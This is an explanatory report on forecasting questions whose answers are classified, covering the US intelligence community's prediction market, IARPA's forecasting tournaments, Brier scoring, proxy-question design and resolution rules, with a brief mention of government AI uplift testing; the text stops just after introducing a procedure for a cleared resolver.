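# Forecasting questions whose answers are classified: the US intelligence community's prediction market, IARPA's tournaments and AI uplift testing

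## The intelligence community's forecasting programmes and the problem of secret answers

From 2010 to 2020 the US intelligence community, the group of federal agencies that includes the CIA and the National Security Agency, ran a prediction market on a classified computer network. Users bet play money on world events, and their trades produced a probability for each event. The community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), also paid university and company teams to collect forecasts from members of the public. Both efforts drew on the old observation that the average of a crowd's guesses can be accurate. In 1906, according to the Los Angeles Times article *America’s top spies go up against a crowd*, the British scientist Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a county fair was very close to the actual weight.

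Nobody can score a forecast without knowing what happened. The news reports the result of an election or a missile launch, but many of the questions intelligence agencies ask are harder to score because the answers may never become public. The same article, from August 2012, said analysts across the agencies might one day jointly estimate, for example, the likelihood that Iran was secretly building a nuclear weapon.

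As far as published accounts show, the intelligence community's prediction market mostly avoided questions with classified answers. It ran on a secret network, but its administrators settled questions mainly from open news, and little has been published about questions they settled on secret evidence alone. That gap matters for newer questions about AI uplift, meaning how much more an attacker can do with an AI model than with other available means. Governments now test models for uplift, and the answer may exist only in a classified test report.

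### Questions, prices and polls

A forecasting question is about a future or unknown fact, and has a closing date and stated rules for deciding the answer. Intelligence reports usually lack such rules. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared the market's forecasts with those in 41 reports, and they made up a passage to show the reports' typical style. In it, analysts expect, with "moderate confidence", that Country X will be "more at risk" of serious fighting inside its borders over the coming year. A year later, no reader could say for certain whether "more at risk" had come true. Their matching forecasting question was whether a lethal confrontation would take place between Group 1 and Group 2 before 1 January 2014, where "lethal confrontation" meant at least 100 combined deaths within a week, with at least ten on each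 side.

A question's resolution is the official decision on its answer, and the resolver is the person or body that makes that decision. In the intelligence community's market, the administrators resolved questions by looking at the ground truth, the facts against which forecasts are scored. When they could not reach a decision, they could void the question, cancelling it without an answer so that no forecast on it counted.

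A prediction market collects forecasts through trading. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) gives the example of an option that pays $1 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon before a set deadline and nothing otherwise. If the option sells for $0.60, the price implies a chance of about 60 percent. Play-money markets work the same way. Suppose a share is worth 100 points if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and it trades at 60. A trader who puts the chance at 75 percent expects 75 points back for every 60 spent, so she buys and pushes the price up, while a trader who puts it at 40 percent sells and pushes the price down. The price settles when traders with points to spend no longer expect to gain by moving it, so it is a kind of average that gives more weight to confident traders with many points.

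In a prediction poll, each participant enters a probability instead of trading, and the organisers combine the entries, either as a plain average or with more weight on people who have forecast well before. Samotin and her co-authors considered polls easier to operate than markets because participants can submit the number they have in mind.

### The Brier score

The most common measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a missile test an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the test takes place and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Answering 50 percent to every yes-or-no question always scores 0.25, so that score is a useful baseline for a forecaster with no information.

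The result of one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. In August 2012 the Irish betting site Intrade sold a contract that paid $10 if Bashar al-Assad ceased to be president of Syria by the end of that year. The Los Angeles Times reported a price of $5.99, which implied a probability of about 60 percent. Assad stayed in office, so the forecast scored about 0.36, worse than a forecast of 50 percent would have. But events with a true chance of 60 percent fail to happen four times in ten, so only an average over many questions can distinguish skill from luck.

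Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 70 percent. If she reports 70 percent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90 percent, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. The unsquared gap lacks this property, because with the same belief she would expect an error of 0.42 if she reported 70 percent and only 0.30 if she reported 100 percent. Stastny and Lehner calculated both measures for the market, got substantively the same results, and published the unsquared one.

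### Clearance and need to know

The US government classifies secrets as confidential, secret or top secret, according to the damage that disclosure would do. A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, that a person may see information up to a given level. The holder must also have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires the information, and the most sensitive material has its own access lists.

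For their study of the 41 reports, Stastny and Lehner could recruit readers only from the limited group of analysts with permission to see all of them. They found five, who had heavy duties elsewhere, and no question got answers from more than four of them. Users of a classified network therefore do not all have access to the same secrets. Two cleared forecasters may know quite different things about the same question, and both may lack the fact that would settle it. Classified ground truth means facts that would settle a question but that only people with the right clearance and a need to know may see.

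### The Intelligence Community Prediction Market

The US government had tried something similar before. In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the military's research arm, planned a site where people could bet real money on events such as coups, assassinations and terrorist attacks. Lawmakers feared that terrorists might profit from their own attacks, and DARPA dropped the plan the day after announcing it.

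IARPA and the office for Analytic Integrity and Standards, part of the staff of the Director of National Intelligence, launched the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) in 2010 on the community's classified network, where the public could not see it. Participants traded points instead of cash, which would have created conflicts of interest. Most questions stayed open for several months to a year. The price moved whenever someone invested, and the administrators recorded every question's probability each day. These records later allowed outsiders to compare the market with written intelligence.

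Another reason for agencies to like a market was that people who hold secrets can use them to influence a price without showing them to each other. The Lowy Institute's *Wanna bet* made this argument for a closed market among the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In such a market, a trader would show how confident she is by the size of her stake and keep her source to herself.

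Accounts differ on who could join the market. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, a critique of the accuracy study, described a market that "only US government intelligence analysts could access". According to other descriptions, all cleared staff and contractors with access to the network could join. Stastny and Lehner described broad participation from across the community but did not define it further. The wider account better fits Marc Koehler, a former Foreign Service officer with postings at the State Department and the Pentagon, whom the NonProphets (2019) podcast introduced as having been the market's top forecaster. Diplomats are not usually intelligence analysts, but a podcast's programme notes are thin evidence, and these do not include which post he held while he was trading.

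The best figures for the market's size, about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, come from a January 2018 IARPA presentation cited by Samotin and colleagues. The final totals must be somewhat higher, since the market ran for about two more years. The average was 44 forecasts per person, but the several hundred people who took part frequently and regularly, out of thousands who had signed on at some point, presumably did most of the trading.

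Few finished intelligence estimates cited the market. One of the 25 national security professionals whom Samotin and her co-authors interviewed put the number at 10 to 20 over the market's whole life. Funding ended in 2020, after no agency had taken the market on permanently. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen 2022) reported that in 2022 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the community's joint estimates, announced a new pilot of a crowd forecasting platform.

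### ACE and the Good Judgment Project

IARPA's public counterpart to the market was Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a research programme that ran from 2010 to 2015. *ACE Forecasting*, a summary on the government's citizen-science site, describes its aim as making forecasts of a broad range of global events more accurate, precise and timely. IARPA ran it as a tournament in which several research teams recruited their own forecasters, received the same kind of questions and competed to find the best way of combining the answers. The teams tried to beat the plain average of forecasts from a control group run by Mitre, a non-profit research contractor. The Los Angeles Times put the budget at $50 million over four years.

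From 2011 IARPA posed about 100 to 150 questions a year, according to Horowitz's *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*. The total had reached about 500 when the tournament closed. Anyone could read the questions and, in most cases, check the answers. Discover's *US Intelligence Agencies Want to Crowdsource the Future* listed some from an early team's website: whether the World Health Organization would declare a flu pandemic in 2011, whether India would get a permanent seat on the UN Security Council that year, and how many members Facebook would have at the end of the year. A later question was whether Kim Jong Un would resign as leader of North Korea before 1 April 2013.

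The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania. It recruited roughly 3,000 amateurs through listservs, social media and its own website, according to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015). The project grouped them into teams and trained them to watch for cognitive biases and to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened. It also used an algorithm to identify the most accurate forecasters, whom it named superforecasters, and to give their predictions more weight. Forecasters did not need a security clearance, though the organisers said that a few across the competing teams worked or had worked for intelligence agencies.

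### Three things that can be secret

"Classified forecasting" can mean that the question, the evidence forecasters use, or the outcome is secret. Each kind of secrecy creates a different difficulty, and any of them can occur without the others. The examples that follow are invented.

A question is secret when its wording reveals sensitive information. Suppose an informant has said that General A is planning a coup, and an agency therefore wants to know whether he will leave his post before 1 March. His departure would be front-page news, so anyone could settle the question, but publishing it would alert the general that someone was watching him. The agency can avoid this by restricting who sees the question, but then fewer people can forecast it.

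Secret evidence is information relevant to a forecast that only some forecasters have. If the question is whether Country Y will test a long-range missile before 1 September, a cleared analyst may have seen satellite pictures of fuel trucks at the launch site, while a member of the public has only Country Y's speeches to go on. The outsider may be at a disadvantage before the event, but both can read about the launch afterwards, and a resolver can score them on equal terms. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment Inc., the consulting firm that grew out of the project, conceded in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that the firm's forecasts add little where public information is scarce, as when leaders base decisions on classified data.

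A secret outcome is an answer that stays hidden after the closing date. Whether a laboratory in Country Z has produced ten kilograms of a nerve agent by 31 December has a definite answer, but the only proof may be an intercepted message. The resolver then needs access that most forecasters lack, and forecasters who lose cannot check the ruling. The score is also sensitive, because anyone who forecast 80 percent and receives a Brier score of 0.04 can work out that the laboratory succeeded.

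The two programmes and a classified test of an AI model sit in different places on this scheme:

| | Question | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPM | Visible only on the classified network | Open news, plus whatever classified reporting each participant could read | Mostly public |
| ACE | Public | Almost entirely public | Public in the published examples |
| Classified AI test | Public or secret, depending on the wording | Mixed | Secret, unless the government publishes the result |

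The ICPM's entry under "Outcome" needs a qualification. The resolution rule that Stastny and Lehner printed put BBC News, Reuters and the website of *The Economist* first, but let administrators use other products and reports, including classified ones, so they could in principle have settled a question about Country Z's laboratory. There is no public record of how often they did this, and the researchers' sample questions are fictional, written to resemble the market's own.

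On the ICPM, the questions were hidden but the answers usually came out in the news. With an AI test, the public could see the question from the first day and might never learn the answer. For example, a public website could safely ask whether Model M, in a government test that ends by 31 December, will at least double the share of novices who complete a set laboratory task, provided the wording did not name the task. Forecasters could draw on the developer's safety reports and published tests of earlier models, and those with clearances might also know of unpublished tests. But only a handful of officials would be allowed to read the report containing the result.

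## Writing the question so that open sources can settle it

Anyone who wants a forecast about a hidden fact must decide early whether to ask about it directly or to use a proxy question, which asks about something publicly visible that stands in for the fact. Only a resolver with the right clearance can settle the direct question. For example, a proxy question could ask whether a government will test a nuclear weapon before 1 June, rather than whether it has secretly decided to, since seismologists in other countries would probably detect the explosion.

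Officials want to know the hidden fact, but uncleared forecasters cannot check how a question about it was resolved. Anyone can forecast a related public event, check the answer and recalculate the scores, but that answers a slightly different question. Ciocca and colleagues asked national security officials whether they would prefer a classified or an unclassified forecasting platform, and the officials saw advantages in having both. They expected a classified platform to be narrower and have fewer participants, but to let analysts use more sensitive information.

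### From an intelligence report to a market question

Stastny and Lehner published the fullest account of how passages from intelligence reports became questions on the ICPM. They wrote the questions for a research study, so their procedure may have been more careful than the market's usual one. The reports dated from October 2012 to May 2014 and covered more than 30 regions. Each report explained what was driving events and made forecasts, and the researchers wanted the forecasts.

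They first flagged passages that could become questions with a checkable outcome, provided the report also gave readers enough information to infer a probability. Their fictional example of a promising passage was a warning about Country X, which mentioned a general risk of violence and the possibility that parts of Group 1 would try to confront Group 2's militia.

The researchers then drafted a question, using the report's wording where they could. "Widespread" violence was too vague, so they asked about a lethal confrontation between the two groups, with a threshold of 100 deaths in a week.

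They also wrote detailed rules for deciding the answer, called resolution language. A major news source had to confirm the event. "Group members" meant militia associated with the group's political party, whether or not they were citizens of Country X. "Before" a date meant no later than 11:59:59 p.m. US Eastern Time on the previous day.

Finally, they sent the passage, the question and the resolution language to the government organisation that had produced the report. The reviewers there did not trade on the market and had not helped write the questions. They could edit the wording, and mostly changed the definitions of vague terms. The organisation could also object if a question distorted the report's meaning.

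The fictional example still has ambiguities, although it was meant to show careful drafting. One version of the definition requires at least ten deaths on each side, and the other omits this condition. If Group 1 lost three fighters and Group 2 lost 97, the answer would be no under the first version and yes under the second. The deadline is also unclear, because the question is about a clash before 1 January but the resolution language allows for one "on or before" that day. The administrators would have a problem if the fighting peaked on New Year's Day. A second reader who tries to invent awkward cases can find such gaps with little effort before the question opens.

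The threshold also changes what forecasters are predicting. If fighting killed 60 militia members a week for ten weeks, most people would call the 600 deaths widespread violence, but the answer would still be no. It would also be no if the militias killed thousands of civilians but few of each other, because only deaths among members of the two groups count. And the original warning was about a rise in risk, which could have been real even if no fighting followed.

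### Precise and fuzzy questions

Stastny and Lehner's final set had 71 questions in this precise style and 28 that they called fuzzy, which stayed closer to the reports' wording. The fuzzy version of the Country X question was whether elements of Group 1 would seek to confront Group 2's militia. Fuzzy questions had no resolution criteria, so the market's administrators would have to decide whether a street protest or a failed ambush counted.

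The administrators settled all 28 vague questions, although the researchers had expected vague questions to go unresolved more often. The administrators gave up on two of the 105 questions in the original set, and both must therefore have been precise. Another four dropped out because of a researcher's error. The market's average error was almost the same for precise and vague questions, at about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

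This supports vague wording less than it seems to, because the administrators settled the fuzzy questions at their own discretion and an outsider cannot tell whether another resolver would have agreed. The same study also shows how differently people can read vague forecasts. For 83 questions, at least two experienced analysts read the source report and estimated the probability it implied. On 22 of those questions, their estimates were at least 50 percentage points apart.

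### The clairvoyance test

A standard check for vagueness is the clairvoyance test, in which the writer imagines giving the question to someone who can see the future perfectly. The question passes if she could answer it without asking what the writer meant. The vague question about Group 1 fails because she could watch every event of the year and still not know whether a shouting match counted as an attempt to confront the militia. The question about 100 deaths passes once the writer tightens its definitions.

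IARPA was interested in the clairvoyance test before ACE began. Its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2010) invited evidence on techniques for getting more accurate judgments from large groups of experts. One technique was to ask clear questions that pass the test, for which the agency cited Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

The clairvoyance test checks only a question's wording. A clairvoyant could easily answer the question about nerve agent in Country Z, but human resolvers may never get the evidence, and if they do, secrecy law may forbid them to announce what it shows.

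The writer therefore also needs to check whether a named person or body, rather than a clairvoyant, could establish the answer and publish it, using sources they can expect to have by a given date. Anyone with access to the major news sites could probably do this for the 100-death question, but there may be nobody who could do it for the nerve agent question.

### The rules of IARPA's public tournaments

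IARPA's tournaments avoided this difficulty by asking only about events that become public. Under *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), IARPA's solicitation for bids, every team was to nominate 50 "real-world, unclassified forecasting problems" before each year's set of questions and supply references for verifying the answers. IARPA would make the final choice. The questions it suggested included whether an incumbent party would win an election, how many mobile phones would be in use worldwide at the end of 2011, and whether a country would default on its debt.

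An earlier plan for ACE included classified questions. In May 2010, the IARPA official Jason Matheny proposed five years of work in slides for prospective bidders, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* (Matheny, 2010). The first four years would use open-source questions, and the last would use a mixture of open-source and classified ones, with intelligence analysts as the forecasters. The solicitation, issued six weeks later, described a four-year programme and listed only unclassified questions, although IARPA still intended a final-year test with intelligence analysts on the community's own "systems and problems". The reason for the change is unclear.

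The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) was a later IARPA programme that combined human forecasters with statistical models. Its manager, Seth Goldstein (2016), in *HFC Proposers’ Day*, listed the topics from which questions might come:

- economic growth, inflation and other macroeconomic measures
- changes of national leader
- national and municipal elections
- conflict within and between states
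- troop deployments and other military events
- terrorist attacks
- disease outbreaks

He planned 350 to 500 questions a year, more than three times as many as in ACE. Research into techniques for writing checkable questions was outside the programme's scope.

A prize contest that IARPA ran alongside HFC in 2018 had a plainer rule about sources. On the website of IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge*, the organisers explained that for widely reported topics they consulted "credible open source media sources" such as Reuters, the BBC and the Associated Press. Other questions could name a particular source, such as data from the UN refugee agency or the credit rating company Moody's. HFC's research teams worked on largely the same questions, so the rule presumably applied to them too.

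IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2*, which began in May 2019 and lasted nine months, used the same approach. Each question came with an authoritative source or a procedure for deciding the answer. It stayed open until its closing date or until the event was "reported as occurring", and entrants might then wait a few weeks for the official data. The organisers expected to ask about 310 questions and ended with 304 resolved and scored, so probably very few were cancelled.

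Public outcomes also made it easier to share the results. In April 2017 IARPA (2017) opened the Good Judgment team's ACE data, with millions of forecasts, to researchers and the public. If the answers had been secret, officials would have had to declassify them or withhold the data needed to score the forecasts.

### What the public record leaves out

These rules narrowed the range of subjects. None of Goldstein's topics concerns a leader's private intentions, an unannounced weapon or the state of a covert programme, although intelligence agencies spend much of their effort on such things. The tournaments therefore measured how accurately forecasters predicted events that become news, and that accuracy may not carry over to hidden events.

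Automation can narrow the range of questions further. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that earlier automated efforts relied on recurring data such as weather and share prices, which limited the variety of questions. Their system uses language models to write and resolve questions on a wider range of subjects, but presumably still needs answers that software can find.

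Question writers can use the visible traces that some hidden subjects leave. One sample question for the 2019 contest was how many missile tests North Korea would conduct that August. Launches usually make the news, so the question is easy to settle. But the count is a poor measure of whether the missiles could deliver a warhead, and a month without launches might result from diplomacy, bad weather or a redesign.

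IARPA also used traces in ForeST, its programme for forecasting science and technology, where one method was to generate questions from indicators in scientific papers and patents. Papers and patents are good evidence of open research, but a laboratory that wants to hide its work does not publish any.

Relying on the press creates another gap between the proxy and the fact. A question that closes when an event is "reported as occurring" is strictly about the report. It may never resolve yes for a battle that kills 100 people in a province no journalist can reach, and it could resolve yes for a battle that never happened if the main news agencies repeat a false report.

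### A secret weapons programme in three wordings

Suppose officials want to know whether Country W is secretly making uranium for a nuclear bomb. The case is invented, and so are all the numbers in it. A writer could choose one of these wordings:

- **Enrichment question:** Will Country W have enriched any uranium to 90 percent or more before 1 January 2028?
- **Inspection question:** Will the International Atomic Energy Agency, the international nuclear inspectorate, state in a public report before 1 January 2028 that it has found such uranium in Country W?
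- **Access question:** Will Country W refuse the inspectors entry to any site before 1 January 2028, according to Reuters, the BBC or the Associated Press?

A clairvoyant could answer any of these questions, but they differ in who else could answer them and how much a reader would learn from the answer.

In this example, there is a 30 percent chance that Country W is secretly enriching uranium. If it is, the inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding the material and reporting it publicly in time. If it is not, there is a 1 percent chance that they mistakenly report enrichment. The chance that Country W refuses entry to a site is 60 percent if it is enriching uranium. If it is not, the chance is still 20 percent, because governments also keep inspectors out of ordinary military bases.

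The chance that the inspection question resolves yes is then 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.067, or about 7 percent. If it resolves yes, the chance of secret enrichment is 0.06 / 0.067, or about 90 percent. If it resolves no, the chance is 0.24 / 0.933, or about 26 percent. The same method gives the figures for the access question.

| | Who can settle it | Chance of a yes | Chance of secret enrichment after a yes | Chance of secret enrichment after a no |
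|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment question | A cleared resolver, unless the facts come out | 30% | Close to 100%, for readers who may see the ruling | Close to 0%, for readers who may see the ruling |
| Inspection question | Anyone who reads the agency's reports | 7% | 90% | 26% |
| Access question | Anyone who follows the news | 32% | 56% | 18% |

A yes to the inspection question would be close to proof, but a no would hardly change anyone's mind, because the inspectors would probably have missed the material even if it existed. The forecast could also mislead an official, who might take a price implying 7 percent for the chance that Country W was making bomb material. In this example, that chance is more than four times higher. Compared with the inspection question, the access question gives weaker evidence if the answer is yes and stronger evidence if it is no.

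The enrichment question is the best worded but the least useful to a reader without clearance, because the chance stays at 30 percent whatever the resolver decides. Even for cleared readers, the figures in the table depend on the resolver having good evidence.

An analyst can also work backwards from a crowd's forecast on a proxy question to the implied chance that the hidden fact is true. That chance is (*p* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*), where *p* is the forecast, *a* is the chance of a yes if the fact is true, and *b* is the chance of a yes if it is false. For a forecast of 32 percent on the access question, the implied chance is (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30.

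But suppose the analyst thinks that a government with nothing to hide would refuse entry only 10 percent of the time. The same forecast now implies (0.32 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.44. The crowd's forecast cannot show which assumption is right, however good the crowd is at forecasting refusals. An analyst would have to learn that from past cases where the hidden facts came out, and there may be only a handful.

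### Clusters of proxy questions

A partial remedy is to write a question cluster, a set of proxy questions about different traces of the same hidden fact. Stastny and Lehner came close to this idea when they described the ICPM's questions as narrow in scope and often indicators of a much wider topic. They did not describe administrators grouping such questions or combining their prices, so the following calculation is a hypothetical illustration.

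Suppose the writer adds a question about whether Country W's published imports of vacuum pumps will at least double in 2027. The chance of a doubling is 50 percent if Country W is enriching uranium and 25 percent if it is not. The initial probability of secret enrichment is 30 percent, which gives odds of 0.43. A refusal is three times as likely with enrichment as without it, and a doubling of pump imports is twice as likely. If both happen, the odds become 0.43 × 3 × 2 = 2.57, or a probability of 72 percent, compared with 56 percent after the refusal alone.

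Multiplying the odds this way is correct only if the traces are independent given the hidden fact, but they often share another cause. Country W might be building a conventional missile factory, which could need vacuum pumps and which it would not want inspectors to see. Suppose that when there is a refusal but no enrichment, the chance of a jump in pump imports is 45 percent instead of 25. A yes to both questions then raises the probability only to 59 percent. A similar problem arises if journalists' reports on several traces rely on the same leaked document.

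Clusters also take more of the forecasters' time. Ciocca and her co-authors recommended that policymakers submit questions and editors refine them, partly to avoid overwhelming participants with too many or overly specific questions. One of their interviewees wanted to know whether a question belonged to a series, so it would help to label the cluster and explain how the questions relate to the hidden fact. That explanation is harmless on a classified network, but on a public website Country W's officials could read it and start buying their pumps through another country.

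## Deciding the answer when some evidence is classified

Stastny and Lehner's accuracy study contains the fullest published guide to how the ICPM's administrators were meant to decide the answer when a question closed. It is a short passage, given as an example of the market's wording, so other questions may have had different rules.

### The ICPM's resolution rule

Under the rule, reporting from BBC News, Reuters or the website of *The Economist* could settle a question, and one outlet was apparently enough. The rule did not rank the three, so if Reuters reported that a coup had succeeded and the BBC that it had failed, the administrator would have had to use a later clause about controversial or uncertain cases.

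A question could also be settled by "at least two independent products or reports" instead of press coverage. Intelligence analysts call a written analysis a product, so the phrase probably covers classified analyses, although it does not mention them. If so, two classified reports could settle a question about an event that no newspaper had covered.

The administrator could also use other sources, such as the CIA World Factbook or Wikipedia, but only if they did not directly contradict either the three outlets' reporting at the time or "multiple classified products". The word "classified" appears nowhere else in the rule. Under this clause, the administrator could not use a source such as Wikipedia if it directly contradicted multiple classified products, but the clause does not make those products a basis for an answer.

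In those cases of substantial controversy or uncertainty, the administrator could refer the question to outside subject matter experts or void it.

The rule is much less clear when the only evidence is classified. Suppose a question asks whether a laboratory in Country Z has produced ten kilograms of a nerve agent by 31 December, and two agencies have each issued a secret analysis concluding that it has. The answer seems to be yes, but both analyses may depend on the same informant, and the rule does not define "independent". If the informant is lying, the second analysis adds no support.

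Analysts may also conclude only that the laboratory has "probably" made the agent, and the administrator then has to decide whether that counts as confirmation. If it does, the market scores its forecasters against other analysts' estimates.

Secret reports and press coverage can also conflict. Suppose the BBC quotes inspectors who visited the laboratory and found nothing. That story supports a no, while the two analyses support a yes, and both count under the rule, which doesn't rank them. An administrator would probably have to treat the case as a controversy and either void the question or consult experts, who would need clearances.

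The most common difficulty may be a lack of public reports. If no news outlet has reported a coup, there was almost certainly no coup, but a secret laboratory could make an agent without any outlet reporting it. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the laboratory has made the agent and, if it has, a 40 percent chance that two reports will confirm this before the administrator rules. If those reports don't appear, the chance that the agent exists is still 0.18 / 0.88, or about 20 percent. An administrator who ruled "no" because of the missing reports would be wrong in about one in five such cases.

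A question's own wording could also be narrower than the general rule. In Stastny and Lehner's fictional example about fighting in Country X, a yes required confirmation by a major news source, so under that wording two classified analyses could not have resolved the question as yes. The specific wording would presumably take precedence, but they did not discuss this.

### Discretion and voiding in practice

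Stastny and Lehner's study is the only detailed public record of the rule in use. Of its original 105 questions, four were dropped because of a researcher's error. The administrators abandoned two others, and Stastny and Lehner did not explain why.

The administrators planned to contact experts about any controversial question, but they did not do so for any question in the study, including the 28 fuzzy ones. The researchers took no part in deciding the answers to the fuzzy questions.

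Stastny and Lehner did not report how many of the 99 remaining answers depended on classified material, only that the administrators relied on the available reporting. Most of those answers were probably public, because although the topics came from sensitive intelligence reports, the researchers wrote the precise questions about events that the press would cover.

The published calibration figures, which compare forecasts with how often events happened, imply that only about a fifth of the events took place. Both the market and the intelligence reports had overestimated the chances. The researchers had no obvious explanation but suspected that the questions were unusually hard. Strict thresholds, such as 100 deaths in a week, would also have made yes answers rarer. So would answering no whenever the press had reported nothing, although there is no evidence that the administrators did this.

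### Whether two judges would agree

Forecasters can be scored fairly only if the answers are right, and one way to check the answers is to see whether two judges working separately agree on them. Mandel objected that nobody had done this for the ICPM study. He considered this a secondary concern because the instructions for deciding outcomes were detailed for all but the fuzzy questions, which seemed to have been easy to answer. He also described the judges as subject-matter experts, although Stastny and Lehner had attributed the decisions to the market's administrators. *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (Lehner and Stastny, 2019) addressed his main criticism, about how they had inferred probabilities from the reports, but did not discuss agreement between judges.

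Two other studies of intelligence forecasts did measure agreement. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, extracted 237 forecasts from 14 documents: nine from the private intelligence company Stratfor, three from the defence publisher Jane's, and two sets of declassified key judgments from US National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence community's joint assessments. Two or sometimes three raters independently researched whether each event had happened. At least one rater for each document was an expert on its subject, and others were researchers skilled at searching public documents.

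The raters read a list of events rewritten in the past tense. They did not see the original document or the probabilities that readers had inferred from it. For each event, they could answer that it had happened, that it had not, that they leaned one way, or that they did not know. If one rater gave an answer and the other did not know, the researchers accepted the answer.

For example, a 2007 estimate on Iraq predicted that outside actors would not be a major driver of violence there, which readers took to imply a probability of 83 percent. One rater judged the forecast false and the other did not know, so it received an error of 0.83 based on one person's reading of "major driver". The raters gave opposite answers on whether Turkey had eliminated a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq, so that forecast went unscored.

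Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied forecasts from the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes assessments for senior officials. The division's analysts had put numerical probabilities on their forecasts in internal versions of reports from March 2005 to December 2011. Two experts from outside the division decided the outcomes. Each judged a separate set of forecasts, except for 50 that both judged as a test.

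| | ICPM study | Lehner and colleagues | Mandel and Barnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided the outcomes | The market's administrators | Two or three raters, both subject experts and document researchers | Two experts from outside the division |
| Evidence | Press first, then other reports, possibly classified | Public documents for the researchers, not specified for the experts | Not specified in the main text |
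| Whether judges could see the forecasts | Yes, since they ran the market | No | Not specified in the main text |
| Agreement between judges | Not tested | 79% where both gave an answer | 90% on 50 forecasts |
| Forecasts without a clear outcome | 2 of 105 | 50 of 237 | 381 of 1,943 |

Raters can agree by chance, which makes 79 percent agreement less impressive. About 61 percent of the forecasts that Lehner and his co-authors scored came true, and two raters who said yes at random 61 percent of the time would agree on just over half the cases. The researchers estimated that each rater was right about 88 percent of the time, because two such raters would agree on 0.88² + 0.12², or 79 percent, of cases. This assumes the raters made their mistakes independently. Two raters misled by the same false news story would agree and both be wrong.

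The Canadian result is better, but it comes from only 50 forecasts, and the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent. The forecasts the judges assessed also varied in clarity. One was that distrust between Country X and Group Y was almost certain to prevent their relationship "from evolving into a stronger alliance". Two well-informed people could easily disagree about whether that came true.

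In both studies, about a fifth of the forecasts had no clear outcome. If the ICPM's fuzzy questions had been equally hard to settle, the chance of settling all 28 would have been about 0.8²⁸, or one in 500. The researchers chose passages that seemed likely to yield checkable questions, which explains part of the difference. But the administrators may also have been more willing than the academic judges to give a definite answer.

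Scores also depend on how unclear cases are handled. Mandel and Barnes left them out of their main result, an average Brier score of 0.074. Including them, with a partial occurrence counted as 0.75, an unknown outcome as 0.5 and a partial non-occurrence as 0.25, worsened the score to 0.090. That is still good, though cancelling questions can bias scores in other ways. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts. The usable ones had verbal probabilities such as "likely", so vague expressions of certainty may be why many of the others were unusable.

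### How much a wrong answer matters

Lehner and colleagues found that their raters' mistakes had surprisingly little effect on measured accuracy. In their example, 75 percent of the forecast events occur and the raters are right 90 percent of the time, so the raters record 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent, as having occurred. The researchers reversed this calculation to adjust their results. Readers had put 51 events at about 90 percent. The raters recorded 80 percent of these as having occurred, and the adjustment raised that to 84 percent.

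They assumed that judges are equally good at recognising events and non-events. That is doubtful for secret programmes, because a judge is probably more likely to miss a hidden laboratory than to imagine one. Most mistakes would then record a true yes as a no, so a forecaster who had correctly said 80 percent would look overconfident.

Errors in judging outcomes also worsen confident forecasters' scores more. A forecaster who says 90 percent and is right nine times in ten has an expected Brier score of 0.09. If a single judge with an error rate of 12 percent decides the outcomes, her expected score worsens to about 0.17. The expected score of an equally well-calibrated forecaster who says 60 percent hardly changes, from 0.240 to 0.245.

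These calculations help in weighing Mandel's objection. The ICPM's average absolute error was 0.114 lower than that of the intelligence reports, and random mistakes in deciding the answers would tend to understate that lead. If the administrators had got one question in ten wrong, regardless of the forecasts, a true average error of *a* would be measured as 0.8*a* + 0.1, and the measured gap between the market and the reports would be a fifth smaller than the true one.

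However, mistaken rulings that leaned towards the market's price could have given the market a lead. The administrators took a daily snapshot of every price, so they knew what the crowd expected when they ruled. This could hardly matter on a clear question, but on a fuzzy one, an administrator who had watched the price stay at 10 percent for six months might have been slower to decide that a street scuffle counted as a confrontation. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the market's lead was about as large on the precise questions as on the fuzzy ones.

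### A procedure for a cleared resolver

The studies suggest how an organisation could use classified evidence to decide the answers to forecasting questions. Some of what follows is inference, and no published account describes an agency doing all of it.

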